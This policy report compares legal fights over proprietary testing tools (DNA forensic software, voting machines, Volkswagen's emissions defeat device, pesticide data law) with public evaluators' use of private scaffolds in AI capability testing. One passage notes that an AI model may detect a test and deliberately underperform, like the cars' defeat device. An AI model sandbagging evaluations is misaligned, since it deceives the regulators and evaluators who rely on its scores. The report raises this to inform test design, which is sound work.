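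Recent government proposals deal with hacking laws instead. In July 2026, Latvia published a draft law that would let researchers look for flaws in the systems of essential services and other regulated organisations, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter on security research. Britain is considering a defence for researchers under its Computer Misuse Act, but *Policy Pulse* reports that it would cover only 300 of 69,600 researchers. Laws like these could protect a tester from prosecution, but they would not require a developer to keep the tester's account open or lend anyone a scaffold.

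### How far the comparison holds

Oracle, Network Associates and CrowdStrike all wanted to prevent criticism of their own products. A capability test evaluates the model, and the scaffold is often only a tool for doing so. A security firm might be delighted for a government to report that its scaffold got a record hacking score from another company's model. The firm would object to the publication of its prompts, while the model's developer might object to the publication of the score. The older disputes resemble capability testing more closely when one company owns both the model and the scaffold.

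Publishing details of an instrument also raises a harder trade secret problem. NSS won its first round because its report revealed nothing about how Falcon worked. A report that lets others reproduce an elicitation result may have to reveal the scaffold owner's secrets, so the Delaware ruling supports a right to publish scores much better than a right to publish methods. Courts can be stricter when a publication reveals more: according to *Policy Pulse*, a federal judge cited trade secrets in July 2026 when ordering the deletion of published research on hacking iPhones.

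None of these rulings forced an owner to supply its product. Anyone could buy Gauntlet, and NSS found a reseller, but nobody sells a developer's internal scaffold. A public evaluator could hardly use another buyer to hide its identity, as NSS allegedly did, because the evaluator depends on developers' trust for access to unreleased models. Even a ban on DeWitt clauses would help only evaluators that already had the scaffold, and the AI product terms discussed earlier do not expressly prohibit publishing scores anyway.

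A government's main advantage over a magazine or testing firm is that it can often settle these questions before the test. CrowdStrike and NSS signed an agreement for a private test, then disputed whether it also barred a public one. An evaluator's agreement with a scaffold's owner should specify whether the evaluator may also test a copy it obtains elsewhere, when it must delete the software, and how long the owner has to check the configuration before publication. But an agency that accepts a publication ban in a negotiated contract will find the ban harder to escape than Network Associates' customers did, because it cannot plausibly claim to have been misled by the wording.

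## Forensic software: secret source code in court

American prosecutors use commercial software to link defendants to DNA samples, and defendants have asked to see the source code behind the results. Database and security vendors tried to control how others tested their products, whereas this software is itself the testing instrument. A public evaluator that tests a model with a company's scaffold is in a similar position to a crime laboratory that uses one of these programs, because both may be unable to inspect the instrument they rely on. Government laboratories that used TrueAllele, a leading DNA program, did not get its source code, according to The Markup's *Powerful DNA Software Used in Hundreds of Criminal Cases Faces New Scrutiny* (2021).

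### How the software turns a sample into a number

A gun that several people have handled may carry a mixture of their DNA. A laboratory copies the DNA at a standard set of locations, called loci, and measures the variants, called alleles, at each one. A person has at most two alleles at a locus, so three or more suggest several contributors. In small samples, some alleles go undetected and stray ones appear, and an analyst often can't tell who contributed what. Probabilistic genotyping software considers many possible combinations of DNA profiles and calculates how well each would explain the measurements. It then compares two hypotheses: that the suspect contributed to the mixture (*Hp*), or that an unrelated person did instead (*Hd*). The result is a likelihood ratio,

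LR = Pr(*E* | *Hp*) / Pr(*E* | *Hd*),

where *E* is the laboratory's data. A ratio of 1,000 means that the data are 1,000 times more probable if the suspect contributed. A ratio below 1 favours the suspect.

Defendants want the source code partly because nobody can measure the true likelihood ratio. A laboratory can check a breath test against a blood sample, but a likelihood ratio depends on assumptions, such as how often alleles go undetected, and programmers build many of these into the code. The code may also differ from the published method.

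### What inspection found in three programs

New York City's Office of Chief Medical Examiner, a government body, developed its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), in 2010. For more than five years it refused to let defence experts review the code, even under a protective order, which is a court order that limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. A federal judge, Valerie Caproni, gave a defence team access under such an order in 2016, according to ABA Journal's *Federal judge releases DNA software source code*. In October 2017 she made the code public at the request of a news organisation, according to ProPublica's *Federal Judge Unseals New York Crime Lab's Software for Analyzing DNA Evidence*.

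The defence experts found an undisclosed step that dropped data. At each locus, FST added up the frequencies of the observed alleles in each of four population groups, and it ignored the locus if the total reached 97% in any group. FST multiplies the ratios from all the loci, so this could change the result a great deal. Ignoring a locus with a ratio of 0.1, which favours the suspect, would make the final ratio ten times larger. The laboratory had added this step in 2011, soon after FST went into use, without telling the state commission that had approved the program. A laboratory official later said in an affidavit that the change did not affect the methodology.

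In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers* (2019), Matthews, Babaeianjelodar and colleagues ran FST with and without the step on the laboratory's own validation samples. The program dropped data in 104 of 439 mixtures, but this changed few conclusions. The laboratory's verbal label for the strength of the evidence changed in 36 of 1,245 comparisons with people who had contributed to the mixtures. In 28,000 comparisons between 40 of the affected mixtures and 700 people who had not contributed, five results changed from correctly excluding someone to wrongly including them, and four changed the other way.

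The failure to disclose the step was more serious than the step's average effect on the results. Investigators used FST in about 1,350 cases, and a defendant in one of the rare affected cases could not have known that the step had changed the result. Matthews and colleagues found no evidence that the laboratory meant to disadvantage defendants. The laboratory stopped using FST after the review.

The errors in STRmix, a competing commercial program, are weaker evidence for the value of reading source code. In 2015, authorities in Queensland, Australia, confirmed that a coding error had affected about 60 criminal cases. Two computer scientists later told a New Jersey court that 24 of the cases had needed new likelihood ratios. The court wrote that the program had produced "false results in sixty cases", but in a footnote it cited a newspaper report that the old and new ratios appeared to be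 the same. The court also acknowledged that testing, rather than reading the code, had first revealed the errors. STRmix (2021) objected that several briefs in that case contained incorrect information about its program.

In *State v. Chun* (2008), the New Jersey Supreme Court considered the Alcotest 7110, a breath-testing machine used in drink-driving cases. The court had ordered the manufacturer, Draeger, to disclose the source code for independent review. Reviewers found an error that could produce a wrong alcohol reading in some cases that required a third breath sample. The court required a correction and a way to recalculate the affected results, but it accepted the machine as reliable subject to conditions.

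### State v. Pickett

Police arrested Corey Pickett in 2017 after a shooting in Jersey City killed one person and wounded a ten-year-old girl. The state laboratory could not interpret the DNA on the guns with ordinary methods, so prosecutors sent the data to Cybergenetics, which makes TrueAllele. The program linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask. His lawyers asked for the source code before cross-examining the company's co-founder, Mark Perlin, at a hearing on whether the method was reliable enough to use at trial.

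In *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), an appeals court reversed a trial judge's refusal to order disclosure of DNA software's source code. It held that if prosecutors rely on novel software of this kind, a defendant who shows a particular need is entitled to the code and related records, such as bug reports and change logs, under a protective order. A judge must consider whether the request has a rational basis, including expert support; how specific it is; whether the court can protect the company's intellectual property; and anything else particular to the case.

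The state relied on 36 validation studies, in which researchers had run TrueAllele on DNA samples. Seven appeared in peer-reviewed journals, and Perlin was an author of six of those and had advised on the seventh. None of the 36 had examined whether the code correctly carried out the published method. Upturn, a nonprofit, added that the version used in Pickett's case was newer than every study the state cited. Eighteen other courts had refused to order access, but the New Jersey judges thought those courts had relied too heavily on Perlin's testimony and on each other's rulings.

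The judges accepted that the code was a trade secret, so they controlled access to it, as courts often do in civil lawsuits, where the party requesting access may be a competitor. The two sides in *Pickett* had already exchanged proposals.

| Term | Cybergenetics' first offer | The defence's proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Place | A separate computer, under supervision and video recording | A separate computer supplied by the company |
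| Notes | Handwritten only, and handed over to the company | Inspection notes, screenshots of relevant lines and use of necessary software |
| Excluded experts | Anyone with a commercial, research or employment interest in competing products | Developers of competing products and anyone with a commercial or employment interest in them |
| Penalty for a breach | An automatic $1 million | Civil and criminal sanctions for wilful violations |

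The company later dropped its demand for the expert's notes but kept most of its other terms. Perlin had estimated that a person reading ten lines an hour would need about eight and a half years to read TrueAllele's 170,000 lines of code. He offered this as an argument against disclosure, but the judges took it as proof that an expert with only a pen and paper could not do a meaningful review. They left the final terms to the trial judge.

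Prosecutors asked the court to reconsider, arguing that it had relied on incorrect information, according to Cybergenetics' *Hudson County files motion for reconsideration* (2021). Later that month, a federal judge in Pennsylvania also ordered disclosure of TrueAllele's code, in *United States v. Ellis* (2021). At first, the defence teams in both cases could only read the code on an iPad and had to take notes by hand. They later won an electronic copy they could run and test, The Markup reports.

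Neither case appears to have produced a published ruling on whether TrueAllele's code was sound. Ellis pleaded guilty, and the renewed proceedings in *Pickett* do not seem to have led to a decision on reliability. The protective orders limited what other defendants could learn. An expert who had reviewed the code for Ellis testified in a later case but did not identify any specific fault in it. He may have found nothing serious, or the order may have stopped him from discussing what he found. That defendant had not asked the court to relax the order.

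### Courts that refused access

A year after *Pickett*, New York's highest court reached the opposite conclusion in *People v Wakefield*. Chief Judge DiFiore (2022) held that the trial court could find TrueAllele generally accepted without disclosure of its code, because validation studies had shown that it gave accurate and reproducible results. The defendant also argued that the code was a witness against him and that he had a constitutional right to confront it. DiFiore replied that source code "is not an entity that can be cross-examined", but Perlin had testified and answered questions.

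DiFiore also noted that the prosecutors did not have the code, so New York's rules at the time did not require them to hand it over. Cybergenetics had run the analysis itself and sent back a report. A public evaluator that sends its tasks to a scaffold's owner likewise receives results without having the scaffold's code.

Three of the judges upheld the conviction only because the other evidence was overwhelming. Judge Jenny Rivera wrote for them that the trial court should not have admitted the TrueAllele results when neither the defence nor independent experts could evaluate the code. The three judges treated access under a protective order as an open question, according to New York Appellate Digest's *The DNA Evidence Generated by the TrueAllele Casework System Was Properly Admitted* (2022).

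In *United States v. Anderson*, the most recent major ruling, Judge Bove (2026) wrote for a federal appeals court that TrueAllele evidence was admissible without the source code. The software had given a likelihood ratio of 11.5 trillion for the defendant's DNA on a gun that police found in a bag in Pennsylvania. The defence had the algorithm, a log of code changes and a chance to run TrueAllele on the case data and about 27,000 other profiles. The court found this enough to make the method testable under *Daubert*, the standard for expert evidence in federal courts.

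Bove wrote that *Daubert* "is not a criminal discovery device". Prosecutors have separate duties to disclose evidence, so the ruling does not settle every demand for source code. It also does not overrule *Pickett*, which rests on New Jersey law.

As further evidence of reliability, Bove noted that five other programs had given ratios similar to TrueAllele's. In Perlin's account in Forensic Magazine's *How Courts Decide When Computer DNA Evidence is Reliable*, however, those ratios range from 1,710 to 17.2 trillion. All five linked the defendant to the gun, but the highest ratio was about ten billion times the lowest. Perlin describes the two programs with ratios in the trillions as the most powerful. The comparison is much stronger evidence that the defendant's DNA was on the gun than it is for the figure of 11.5 trillion.

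### Whether testing can replace reading the code

The legal scholar Rebecca Wexler made the best-known case against this secrecy in *Life, Liberty, and Trade Secrets* (2018). She argues that courts should not recognise a trade secret privilege in criminal cases, meaning a right to withhold relevant evidence because it is commercially valuable. Trade secret law exists to stop competitors from misusing a company's information, and a defendant who checks the evidence is not a competitor. Judges can already reject irrelevant requests and use protective orders to prevent leaks, so a privilege would add little protection for honest companies and would let others hide faults. It would also give a defendant facing prison less access to evidence than a business gets when it sues a rival.

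Vendors reply that a program should be judged by testing it. Perlin told the New York court that validation concerns the reliability of the software, "not the text of the code". A laboratory can mix DNA from known people, run the program and count how often it misses a contributor or implicates someone else. In one study by Perlin and Virginia's forensic laboratory, TrueAllele wrongly implicated someone in 0.005% of comparisons. Someone reading the code may find many errors that never affect a result. A defence expert in *Anderson* cited an average of six errors per thousand lines of software, which would mean about 1,000 errors in TrueAllele. The defence did not connect that average to a specific fault in the program.

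Testing works well for ordinary ratios but cannot directly check enormous ones. If a program's ratios are correct, they should average 1 for random people who did not contribute, so no more than one in *k* of those people should get a ratio of *k* or higher. In 28,000 comparisons, there should be no more than about 28 ratios above 1,000, so a tester can check whether they turn up too often. Checking a ratio of 11.5 trillion the same way would take many trillions of comparisons. The government's expert in *Anderson* estimated an error rate of one in 146 trillion, which can only be a projection.

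Tests also provide little evidence about conditions they did not include. In 2025, a federal judge in New York excluded DNA evidence from a comforter without needing to find a coding error, partly because of gaps in what the laboratory had shown it could do. Six biological relatives had used the comforter, which made the analysis unusually complex, according to NACDL's *United States v. Tyler Scott Johnston*.

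The vendors are right that testing is better evidence of overall accuracy than reading the code, and the STRmix errors support them. But FST's undisclosed step shows that a program can change after it passes validation. Reading the code revealed the step, and running the program with and without it showed how much it mattered. Defendants who get only one kind of access would do best with a copy they can run, along with the version history.

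### NIST's review of DNA mixture methods

Validation studies can settle this argument only if outsiders can see the data. In a June 2021 draft report, NIST reviewed the methods for interpreting DNA mixtures. It found "not enough publicly available data to enable an external and independent assessment" of their reliability, according to HSToday. Laboratories usually don't publish their internal validation studies, and published articles often summarise results without giving the data for each sample. NIST encouraged laboratories to publish that data and to take part in studies in which several laboratories analyse the same samples.

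NIST published the final report in December 2024 and says it considered 63 sets of comments, which ran to almost 450 pages. Bove points out that the final version kept the finding about public data but dropped a concern that there were no accepted criteria for complex mixtures with little DNA. The change mattered because another federal appeals court had relied on the draft in a STRmix case, *United States v. Russell* (2024).

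NIST's finding means that outsiders lack the data to judge how reliable the programs are and under what conditions, not that the programs are unreliable. CAISI, which is part of NIST, could apply the same standard to AI evaluations by publishing results for each task. Readers could then see where a scaffold succeeds and fails without having access to its code.

### The hacking tool in United States v. Michaud

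DNA software is a commercial secret, but publishing it would not help anyone commit a crime, so *United States v. Michaud*, a case in Washington state, is a better comparison for a hacking scaffold. In early 2015, the FBI took over a website for sharing images of child abuse and kept it running for about two weeks. Visitors used Tor, software that hides a person's internet address. The FBI used a flaw in the Tor browser to install code on visitors' computers that sent their real addresses to investigators.

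Jay Michaud, one of the people charged, asked for the full code, including the part that exploited the flaw. His lawyers wanted to check whether the FBI had done more to his computer than it admitted. The government refused, even though a protective order was available. In 2016, after a secret hearing, Judge Robert Bryan accepted that the government had good reason to withhold the code but found that Michaud needed it for a fair defence. He therefore excluded the evidence that depended on it.

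Prosecutors dropped the charges in *Michaud* in March 2017. They told the court that they had to choose between disclosing classified information and dismissing the case, and that disclosure was "not currently an option". They asked for a dismissal that would let them refile the charges if they could later disclose the code. *Michaud* is unusual because judges in most of the related cases did not order disclosure.

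The government was protecting an investigative method that still worked, so a company's consent would have made no difference. Mozilla, which makes the browser that Tor's is based on, had asked for details of the flaw so that it could protect its users, but Bryan refused. A public evaluator with an effective hacking scaffold could face the same choice between keeping the tool secret and using its results in public, because a judge might not allow both if an official decision depended on the results.

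### Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707

A proposed federal rule, Rule 707, would apply when a party offers machine-generated evidence without an expert witness (draft quoted in Bexis 2025). A judge could admit the evidence only if it met the requirements that Rule 702 sets for expert testimony, such as reliable methods. The rule would probably not have changed the TrueAllele cases, because Perlin testified as an expert. The draft covers whether a court may admit the evidence, and does not require a company to disclose source code.

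A federal committee heard testimony on the proposal at two hearings and received more than 70 written comments, according to the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' *Evidence Rules Agenda Book* (2026). Williams's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* (2026) reported that the Justice Department argued that Rule 702 already covered such evidence and that the new rule addressed speculative future needs. In June 2026, the committee that oversees all the federal procedural rules sent the draft back for revision and further study. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) reported plans for a small conference on it in the autumn. The proposal does not appear to have advanced since.

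### Rights that readers of AI evaluations lack

Pickett could get TrueAllele's code because prosecutors wanted to use its results against him. If a vendor refuses to disclose its code, a judge can exclude the evidence, which gives prosecutors a reason to press the vendor or choose another program. A member of the public who doubts an AI evaluation has no comparable power, because there is no trial from which to exclude it, and American freedom of information law largely protects a company's scaffold from disclosure.

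The public got FST's code only after a defence team forced the laboratory to produce it in a criminal case. The digital rights group EFF argued in *Ellis* that secret forensic software also conflicts with the public's right to oversee criminal trials. That argument does not apply to an AI evaluation that never reaches a court.

A developer might have stronger rights than the public. If the European Commission fined a developer because of an evaluation, the developer could challenge the decision and ask to see the evidence behind it. If the Commission had used a security firm's scaffold, the firm might have to show it to the developer's experts. The developer could be one of the firm's competitors, which would make the dispute more like a patent case than *Pickett*. When a security firm lends its scaffold for regulatory work, the loan agreement should cover this possibility.

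Secret code is less of a problem for some AI results than for a likelihood ratio. An evaluator can confirm that a model's answer to a hacking test is correct without reading the scaffold's code. If the model fails, the result is harder to interpret, because a hidden fault in the scaffold, like the one in FST, could have caused the failure.

Governments can also set conditions when they buy software, and their power to do so doesn't depend on anyone's right to a fair trial. Matthews and colleagues recommend that public laboratories favour open-source programs and products that come with bug records, test plans and design documents. They also oppose contract clauses that prevent outside review or the publication of results. An evaluator could ask a scaffold's owner for the same terms, including controlled inspection where the owner won't release the code. FST also shows why a contract should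 require the owner to report every change after validation, so that the evaluator can rerun its validation tests on the new version before relying on the scores.

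## Regulatory testing: voting machines, vehicles and chemicals

In the United States, carmakers and pesticide companies need approval to sell their products, and voting machines need approval in most states. A regulator can withhold approval until a company cooperates, so it has more power over trade secrets than a defendant or a software customer has. This power did not stop a laboratory from certifying a voting machine without seeing all its software, Volkswagen from programming cars to recognise an emissions test, or a large testing company from inventing data on pesticides.

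### California's review of voting machines

In 2007, California's secretary of state, Debra Bowen, hired the University of California to examine voting systems that the state had already approved. The manufacturers, Diebold, Hart InterCivic and Sequoia, treated their source code as a trade secret. According to the secretary of state, separate teams read the code, attacked the machines, studied the documents and tested whether voters with disabilities could use them.

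Eight people reviewed Sequoia's source code, which they had for six weeks. *Source Code Review of the Sequoia Voting System* (Blaze, Cordero and colleagues, 2007) describes a room with a monitored alarm, special locks and a safe for the drives. The building's cleaners could not enter the room. The computers had no internet connection, and the team destroyed the company's material when it finished.

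The *Security Plan for Red Team Testing* (2007) barred the teams that attacked the voting machines from discussing their findings until the state published the final report or 45 days had passed since the teams submitted it, whichever came first. The state therefore could not suppress the findings indefinitely. An AI evaluator lacks this protection if its contract requires a company's approval to disclose findings and sets no deadline for that approval.

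Each source code team's findings went into a public report. The report on Sequoia used numbered markers to refer to a confidential annex, which held file names, function names and line numbers. Readers learned, for example, that Sequoia had apparently built the same cryptographic keys into all its machines, but not where in the code to find them. Keeping the annex confidential protected the company's property and may have made attacks slightly harder. The commercial reason was probably the stronger one, because Blaze and colleagues thought a sophisticated attacker could probably repeat their attacks without the code.

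*Overview of Red Team Reports* (Bishop, 2007) states that the attack teams showed they could compromise all three systems. On 3 August, Bowen withdrew the systems' approval and restored it under stricter security conditions. The state took longer to publish the reports on the companies' documents. In September, Gideon (2007) complained in *Only Three-Quarters Of the Review Reports Have Been Released* that they were still missing, though the state later published them.

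The review was less complete than its nickname, "top-to-bottom", suggests. Blaze and colleagues estimated that a trained engineer can inspect about 100 lines of code an hour. That is ten times the speed TrueAllele's maker assumed, but the team would still have needed more than a year to read Sequoia's 800,000 lines, so it concentrated on the parts most important to security. The team also lacked some of the tools needed to turn the source code into a working program, and did not check whether the code matched the software on the machines.

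Like voting machine examiners, evaluators who inspect a scaffold's source code cannot be sure they have read the version that produced the score unless they can build the program themselves. California now requires voting machine companies to deposit their source code with an approved escrow facility, a third party that stores it. The California Elections Code requires the deposit to include instructions for compiling the code. New voting systems also undergo a full source code review.

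The published findings did not always influence other regulators. Several of the reviewers later wrote to the federal Election Assistance Commission, which certifies voting systems. According to Hall's *CA TTBR Investigators Send Letter to the EAC*, they objected that the commission and one of its laboratories had disregarded technical findings from state reviews. The laboratory had argued that the risk depended almost entirely on election procedures, according to the letter as quoted in The Brad Blog's *CA Computer Scientists Charge U.S. EAC Misused Security Findings from Landmark E-Voting*. The reviewers replied that the machines' protections were inadequate whatever the procedures.

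### Sequoia's threat and the New Jersey study

Local governments had less power than California because most bought the machines on the company's terms. In 2007, Joseph Lorenzo Hall examined 55 voting system contracts. They were not a representative sample, but they show what some officials had accepted. Hart's contracts banned the publication of benchmark results. A 2001 Diebold contract required Alaska to install the company's unsolicited changes within ten days, so officials could be running software they had never tested. Some states negotiated better terms. Ohio could take the source code out of escrow for an audit, but Hall found only one small jurisdiction with a comparable right.

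In New Jersey's presidential primary of February 2008, at least 37 Sequoia machines reported more votes in a party's primary than there were voters in it. Officials in Union County asked Princeton computer scientists Ed Felten and Andrew Appel to examine the machines. Sequoia threatened the county with legal action under its licence. In an email to the professors, reproduced in Princeton CITP's *Interesting Email from Sequoia*, the company said it had hired lawyers to stop "any non-compliant analysis" and would also act against reports on how its software behaved.

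The county had signed Sequoia's licence, but the professors had not. Mark (2008) reported in *N.J. Bows to Sequoia Pressure* that New Jersey officials dropped the request four days after the email. A commenter on Felten's post, who claimed to have taken part in California's review, wrote that the university had employed all the reviewers so that the state could shield them from lawsuits.

Appel got access a few months later through a lawsuit that campaigners had brought against the state in 2004. The judge ordered the state to provide machines and source code, and let Sequoia join the case to defend its intellectual property. *The New Jersey Voting-machine Lawsuit and the AVC Advantage DRE Voting Machine* (Appel, Ginsburg and colleagues, 2009) describes months of negotiation over a protective order. That order allowed up to nine experts to work for 30 days in a room at the state police headquarters.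 They could bring software in on USB drives but could not take data out on them.

Six experts found that someone could replace a chip in seven minutes, including picking the lock, and that the new chip could steal votes without detection. Sequoia asked the court to remove many paragraphs from the public report, saying they contained trade secrets. The judge, rather than the company, decided what counted as a secret, and removed four paragraphs and some appendices pending a hearing.

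The study also showed how little the official certification had covered. Sequoia had hired Wyle Laboratories to test the machine but had not given it several software components, including a start-up file through which malicious software could spread. Sequoia's documents also claimed that cryptographic signatures protected the vote totals, but Appel and colleagues found none in the code. A regulator relying on the documents would have believed in a safeguard that did not exist. For the same reason, a developer's description of its scaffold is a poor substitute for a copy the evaluator can run.

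### Volkswagen's defeat device

In modern cars, a computer called the engine control unit controls how much fuel is injected and how hard the emissions equipment runs. Bosch made this computer for Volkswagen's diesel cars and wrote its code, and Volkswagen set many of the values the code used. American regulators saw Volkswagen's application for approval and measured the exhaust while the car ran on rollers in a laboratory, but they did not normally read the code.

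In a vehicle emissions test, the driver follows a published pattern of speeds so any laboratory can repeat the measurement. The main American test simulates 11 miles of city driving in about 31 minutes. Because the pattern is public, a carmaker can program a car to recognise it. Volkswagen's cars ran their emission controls fully during tests and reduced them on the road, where some produced up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. The company sold about 590,000 of these vehicles in the United States, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

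Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy in 2014 while working for the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit. They fitted diesel cars with portable instruments and drove the cars on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the legal limit, while a BMW averaged at or below it, according to Scientific American's *Volkswagen Uses Software to Fool EPA Pollution Tests*. The BMW's result showed that a diesel car could meet the limit on the road and that the instruments were probably working.

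The researchers needed no code or permission from Volkswagen because the law limited emissions they could measure at the exhaust pipe, and they had their own instruments and could get the cars. Under these conditions, outside testing is enough to show that a product breaks a limit.

It could not show why, because a faulty part might also have caused high emissions, and the rules allowed carmakers to reduce emission controls in some circumstances, such as starting the engine or preventing an accident. For more than a year, Volkswagen blamed technical problems. In September 2015, after regulators had refused to approve its 2016 diesel models without an explanation, it admitted that its cars had a second set of engine settings intended to run only during certification tests, as DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports. In November, California's air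 regulator, CARB (2015), told the company that its applications for larger diesel cars had not mentioned a defeat device either.

Outsiders worked out the details from the code. Felix Domke, a security researcher, bought a similar engine control unit on eBay for about €150 and found the relevant instructions in it (*A Hacker's Look at Dieselgate*, 2015). In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues used his results and Bosch technical documents that car enthusiasts had posted online. They found that the software stored pairs of curves giving the minimum and maximum distance a car would have covered at each moment of a standard test. As long as the car's distance stayed between the two curves of any pair, the software treated the drive as a test.

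Contag and colleagues then wrote a program that searched for such curves automatically and found possible defeat devices in 406 of 926 versions of engine software. They also found a simpler device in the Fiat 500X, which fully used certain emission controls only for roughly the first 27 minutes of driving. Reading the code explained the road test results and uncovered cheating that a short test would have missed.

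American copyright law made this kind of research risky. In July 2015, two months before it accused Volkswagen, the EPA advised against letting car owners bypass the digital locks on vehicle software because it feared they would disable emission controls.

An AI model may also detect a test and perform below its ability, much as the cars changed their behaviour, which is another reason to distrust a low score. Varying the tasks and scaffolds makes a test harder to detect.

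Keeping test conditions secret conflicts with making results reproducible. Regulators published the driving pattern so that others could check their results, and Volkswagen exploited it. After the scandal, the EPA added checks for defeat devices whose exact conditions carmakers could not predict. An AI evaluator's private test questions can serve the same purpose.

### Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto

A company that wants to sell a new pesticide in the United States has to give the EPA studies of the product's effects on health and the environment, so the regulator sees the company's confidential data from the start. Monsanto had spent more than $23.6 million on its studies by the time it challenged a 1978 law that let the EPA publish much of the data and use it to judge other companies' products.

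In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the US Constitution. If the government discloses them, that can be a "taking" for which it must pay compensation. Monsanto's claim depended on what the company could reasonably have expected when it submitted its data.

| When Monsanto submitted the data | What the law said then | Could disclosure be a taking? |
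|---|---|---|
| Before 22 October 1972 | Pesticide law did not guarantee secrecy | No |
| From then until 30 September 1978 | The EPA could not disclose data that the company had marked as trade secrets | Yes, if Monsanto did not receive adequate compensation |
| After 30 September 1978 | The EPA could publish health and safety data and let other applicants rely on it, under stated conditions | No |

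Monsanto had argued that the Trade Secrets Act, the criminal law that now binds CAISI's staff, protected its oldest data. The Court said the Act did not guarantee companies confidentiality. It also refused to block disclosure, because Monsanto could sue for compensation afterwards.

The ruling suggests that Congress could pass an AI testing law that lists in advance which parts of a scaffold the government may keep, share or publish. A developer would have a weak claim over anything it submitted after the law passed, but a stronger one over a scaffold it had already lent under a promise of secrecy.

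Giving developers notice may not be enough to make such a law valid. Monsanto received something valuable in exchange for its data, namely permission to sell pesticides. In *Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002), a federal appeals court struck down a Massachusetts law that could have made tobacco companies' secret ingredient lists public, even though the law gave them notice. A law that demanded scaffolds and offered developers nothing in return could meet the same objection.

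The pesticide law generally protects manufacturing processes and the identity of inactive ingredients, but it opens the studies of harm to the public. People who request the data must affirm that they will not pass it to foreign or multinational pesticide companies. An AI law could similarly treat scores and evidence of danger differently from a scaffold's prompts and code.

### Paying for earlier data

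Companies often want to sell a pesticide with the same active ingredient as an existing one. Repeating all the studies would waste money and laboratory animals, so the law lets them rely on the earlier data under these rules.

1. For ten years after the EPA approves a new active ingredient, other companies need the original company's permission to rely on its data.
2. After that, until 15 years from the date of submission, they can rely on the data without permission if they offer to pay.
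3. If the companies cannot agree on a price within 90 days, either can ask for binding arbitration. The EPA does not set the price, and it can approve the new product while they argue.
4. After 15 years, the data is free to use.

The law gives arbitrators no formula. In an early case, they awarded a company called Stauffer half of its testing costs plus a royalty on its competitor's sales. The competitor might have considered paying only half the costs fair, but Stauffer had also enabled it to enter the market much sooner. The Supreme Court upheld the arbitration system in *Thomas v. Union Carbide* (1985).

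AI developers could not share test results this way, because one model's score is little guide to another's abilities, whereas two companies' versions of a pesticide can have the same active ingredient. But developers could share the cost of a tool. If a regulator required them all to test for hacking ability with one security firm's scaffold, each could pay the firm a share of its costs. An arbitrator could settle disputes over payment, so the firm could not charge whatever it liked.

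A pesticide company can pay for the right to rely on another company's study, while the original company can keep its full records. A similar scheme for AI would set the price of a test, but paying would not necessarily give anyone a copy of the scaffold or settle who could inspect it.

### How countries accept each other's chemical data

Shared data is useful only if it is genuine. In the 1970s, American inspectors discovered that Industrial Bio-Test Laboratories, which tested pesticides and drugs for many companies, had fabricated results. A court convicted three of its former staff in 1983. Regulators had received the firm's reports, but nobody had routinely checked them against what happened in the laboratory.

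The United States responded with rules on good laboratory practice, which require a written plan, complete records, stored raw data and an internal quality check by people who don't conduct the study. In 1981, the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, made similar rules part of its Mutual Acceptance of Data system.

If a laboratory in one OECD country follows an OECD test guideline and good laboratory practice, the other members have to accept its data for their own assessments. National inspectors monitor the laboratories. Several countries outside the OECD, including India and Brazil, have joined the system. In 2019 the OECD estimated that the chemicals programme behind it saved governments and companies more than €309 million a year.

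The countries have to accept the data, but one can still ban a chemical that another permits based on the same study. This may make a similar rule for AI easier for governments to accept, because Britain could use CAISI's transcripts and still set its own threshold for danger. The rule would also require a regulator to accept the data, which the federal election commission did not have to do when it received California's findings.

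### Test methods with an owner

Some chemical test methods contain patented or secret parts, which makes them the closest comparison with proprietary scaffolds. In the test for skin irritation, for example, a laboratory puts a chemical on a small piece of human skin grown from cells and classifies the chemical as an irritant if half the cells or fewer survive. EpiSkin, one of the tissues used in this test, belongs to L'Oréal. Other cosmetics companies may therefore have to buy a competitor's product to carry out a regulatory test, just as a public evaluator may need one developer's scaffold to test another's model.

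OECD guidance from 2019 addresses the risk that official approval of a method will give its owner a monopoly. It calls for owners to license protected parts on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and for published performance standards so that others can develop equivalent methods.

A performance standard lists the essential features of the method, gives a set of reference chemicals with known effects, and states how accurate and consistent the results must be. The standard for skin irritation has 20 reference chemicals, and a new tissue must correctly identify at least 80% of the irritants and 70% of the harmless substances. The European body that validates alternatives to animal tests endorsed EpiSkin in 2007. It endorsed two other tissues the next year, after their makers had shown that they performed comparably, which they could do without L'Oréal's recipe for EpiSkin.

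The guidance is not binding, and a fair licence can still be expensive for a small laboratory. Performance standards are harder to write for complicated methods. GARDskin, a test for skin allergies from the Swedish company SenzaGen, measures the activity of about 200 genes and uses a trained statistical model to classify each chemical. A competing test that matched its results on a few reference chemicals might still classify others differently.

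### What AI testing has and lacks

| Feature | Where regulators use it | Position in AI testing |
|---|---|---|
| Approval before sale | All three fields | No general requirement for advanced models |
| Confidential access to the product's internals | Voting machines | Partial: by agreement in the US and Britain, with legal powers in the EU; access to scaffolds is uncertain |
| Public findings with a confidential annex | Voting machines | Some private evaluators have similar arrangements; governments' terms are mostly unpublished |
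| Independent instruments | Vehicles | Yes, including Inspect, but they may be weaker for specialist hacking tests |
| Tests the maker cannot predict | Vehicles | Partial, through private test questions |
| Disclosure rules fixed before submission | Pesticides | Partial: secrecy laws apply, but no law says which parts of a scaffold will become public |
| Payment for using another company's test work | Pesticides | Only through individual contracts |
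| Inspected laboratories and mutual acceptance | Chemicals in general | No |
| Fair licences and performance standards for owned methods | Chemicals in general | No |

AI testing is strongest where a single evaluator can act alone, as UK AISI does when it writes its own scaffolds. Most of the features it lacks require several parties to accept a common rule, or a legislature to impose one.

Approval before sale would be the hardest to introduce, and it explains much of the regulators' success. Volkswagen confessed when it could not get approval to sell its new cars, and California could set conditions because counties needed state-approved machines. CAISI and UK AISI have no comparable power over a developer that refuses to share a scaffold. Mutual acceptance would also take time, because the OECD system relies on detailed test guidelines and national inspectors, which AI testing lacks.

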